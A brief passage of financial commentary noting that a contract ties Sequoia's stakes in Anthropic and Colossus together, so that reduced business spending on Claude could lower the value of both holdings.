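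The contract also links the two holdings. If businesses spend less on Claude, Anthropic may spend less on Colossus, and Sequoia's shares in both companies could lose value.
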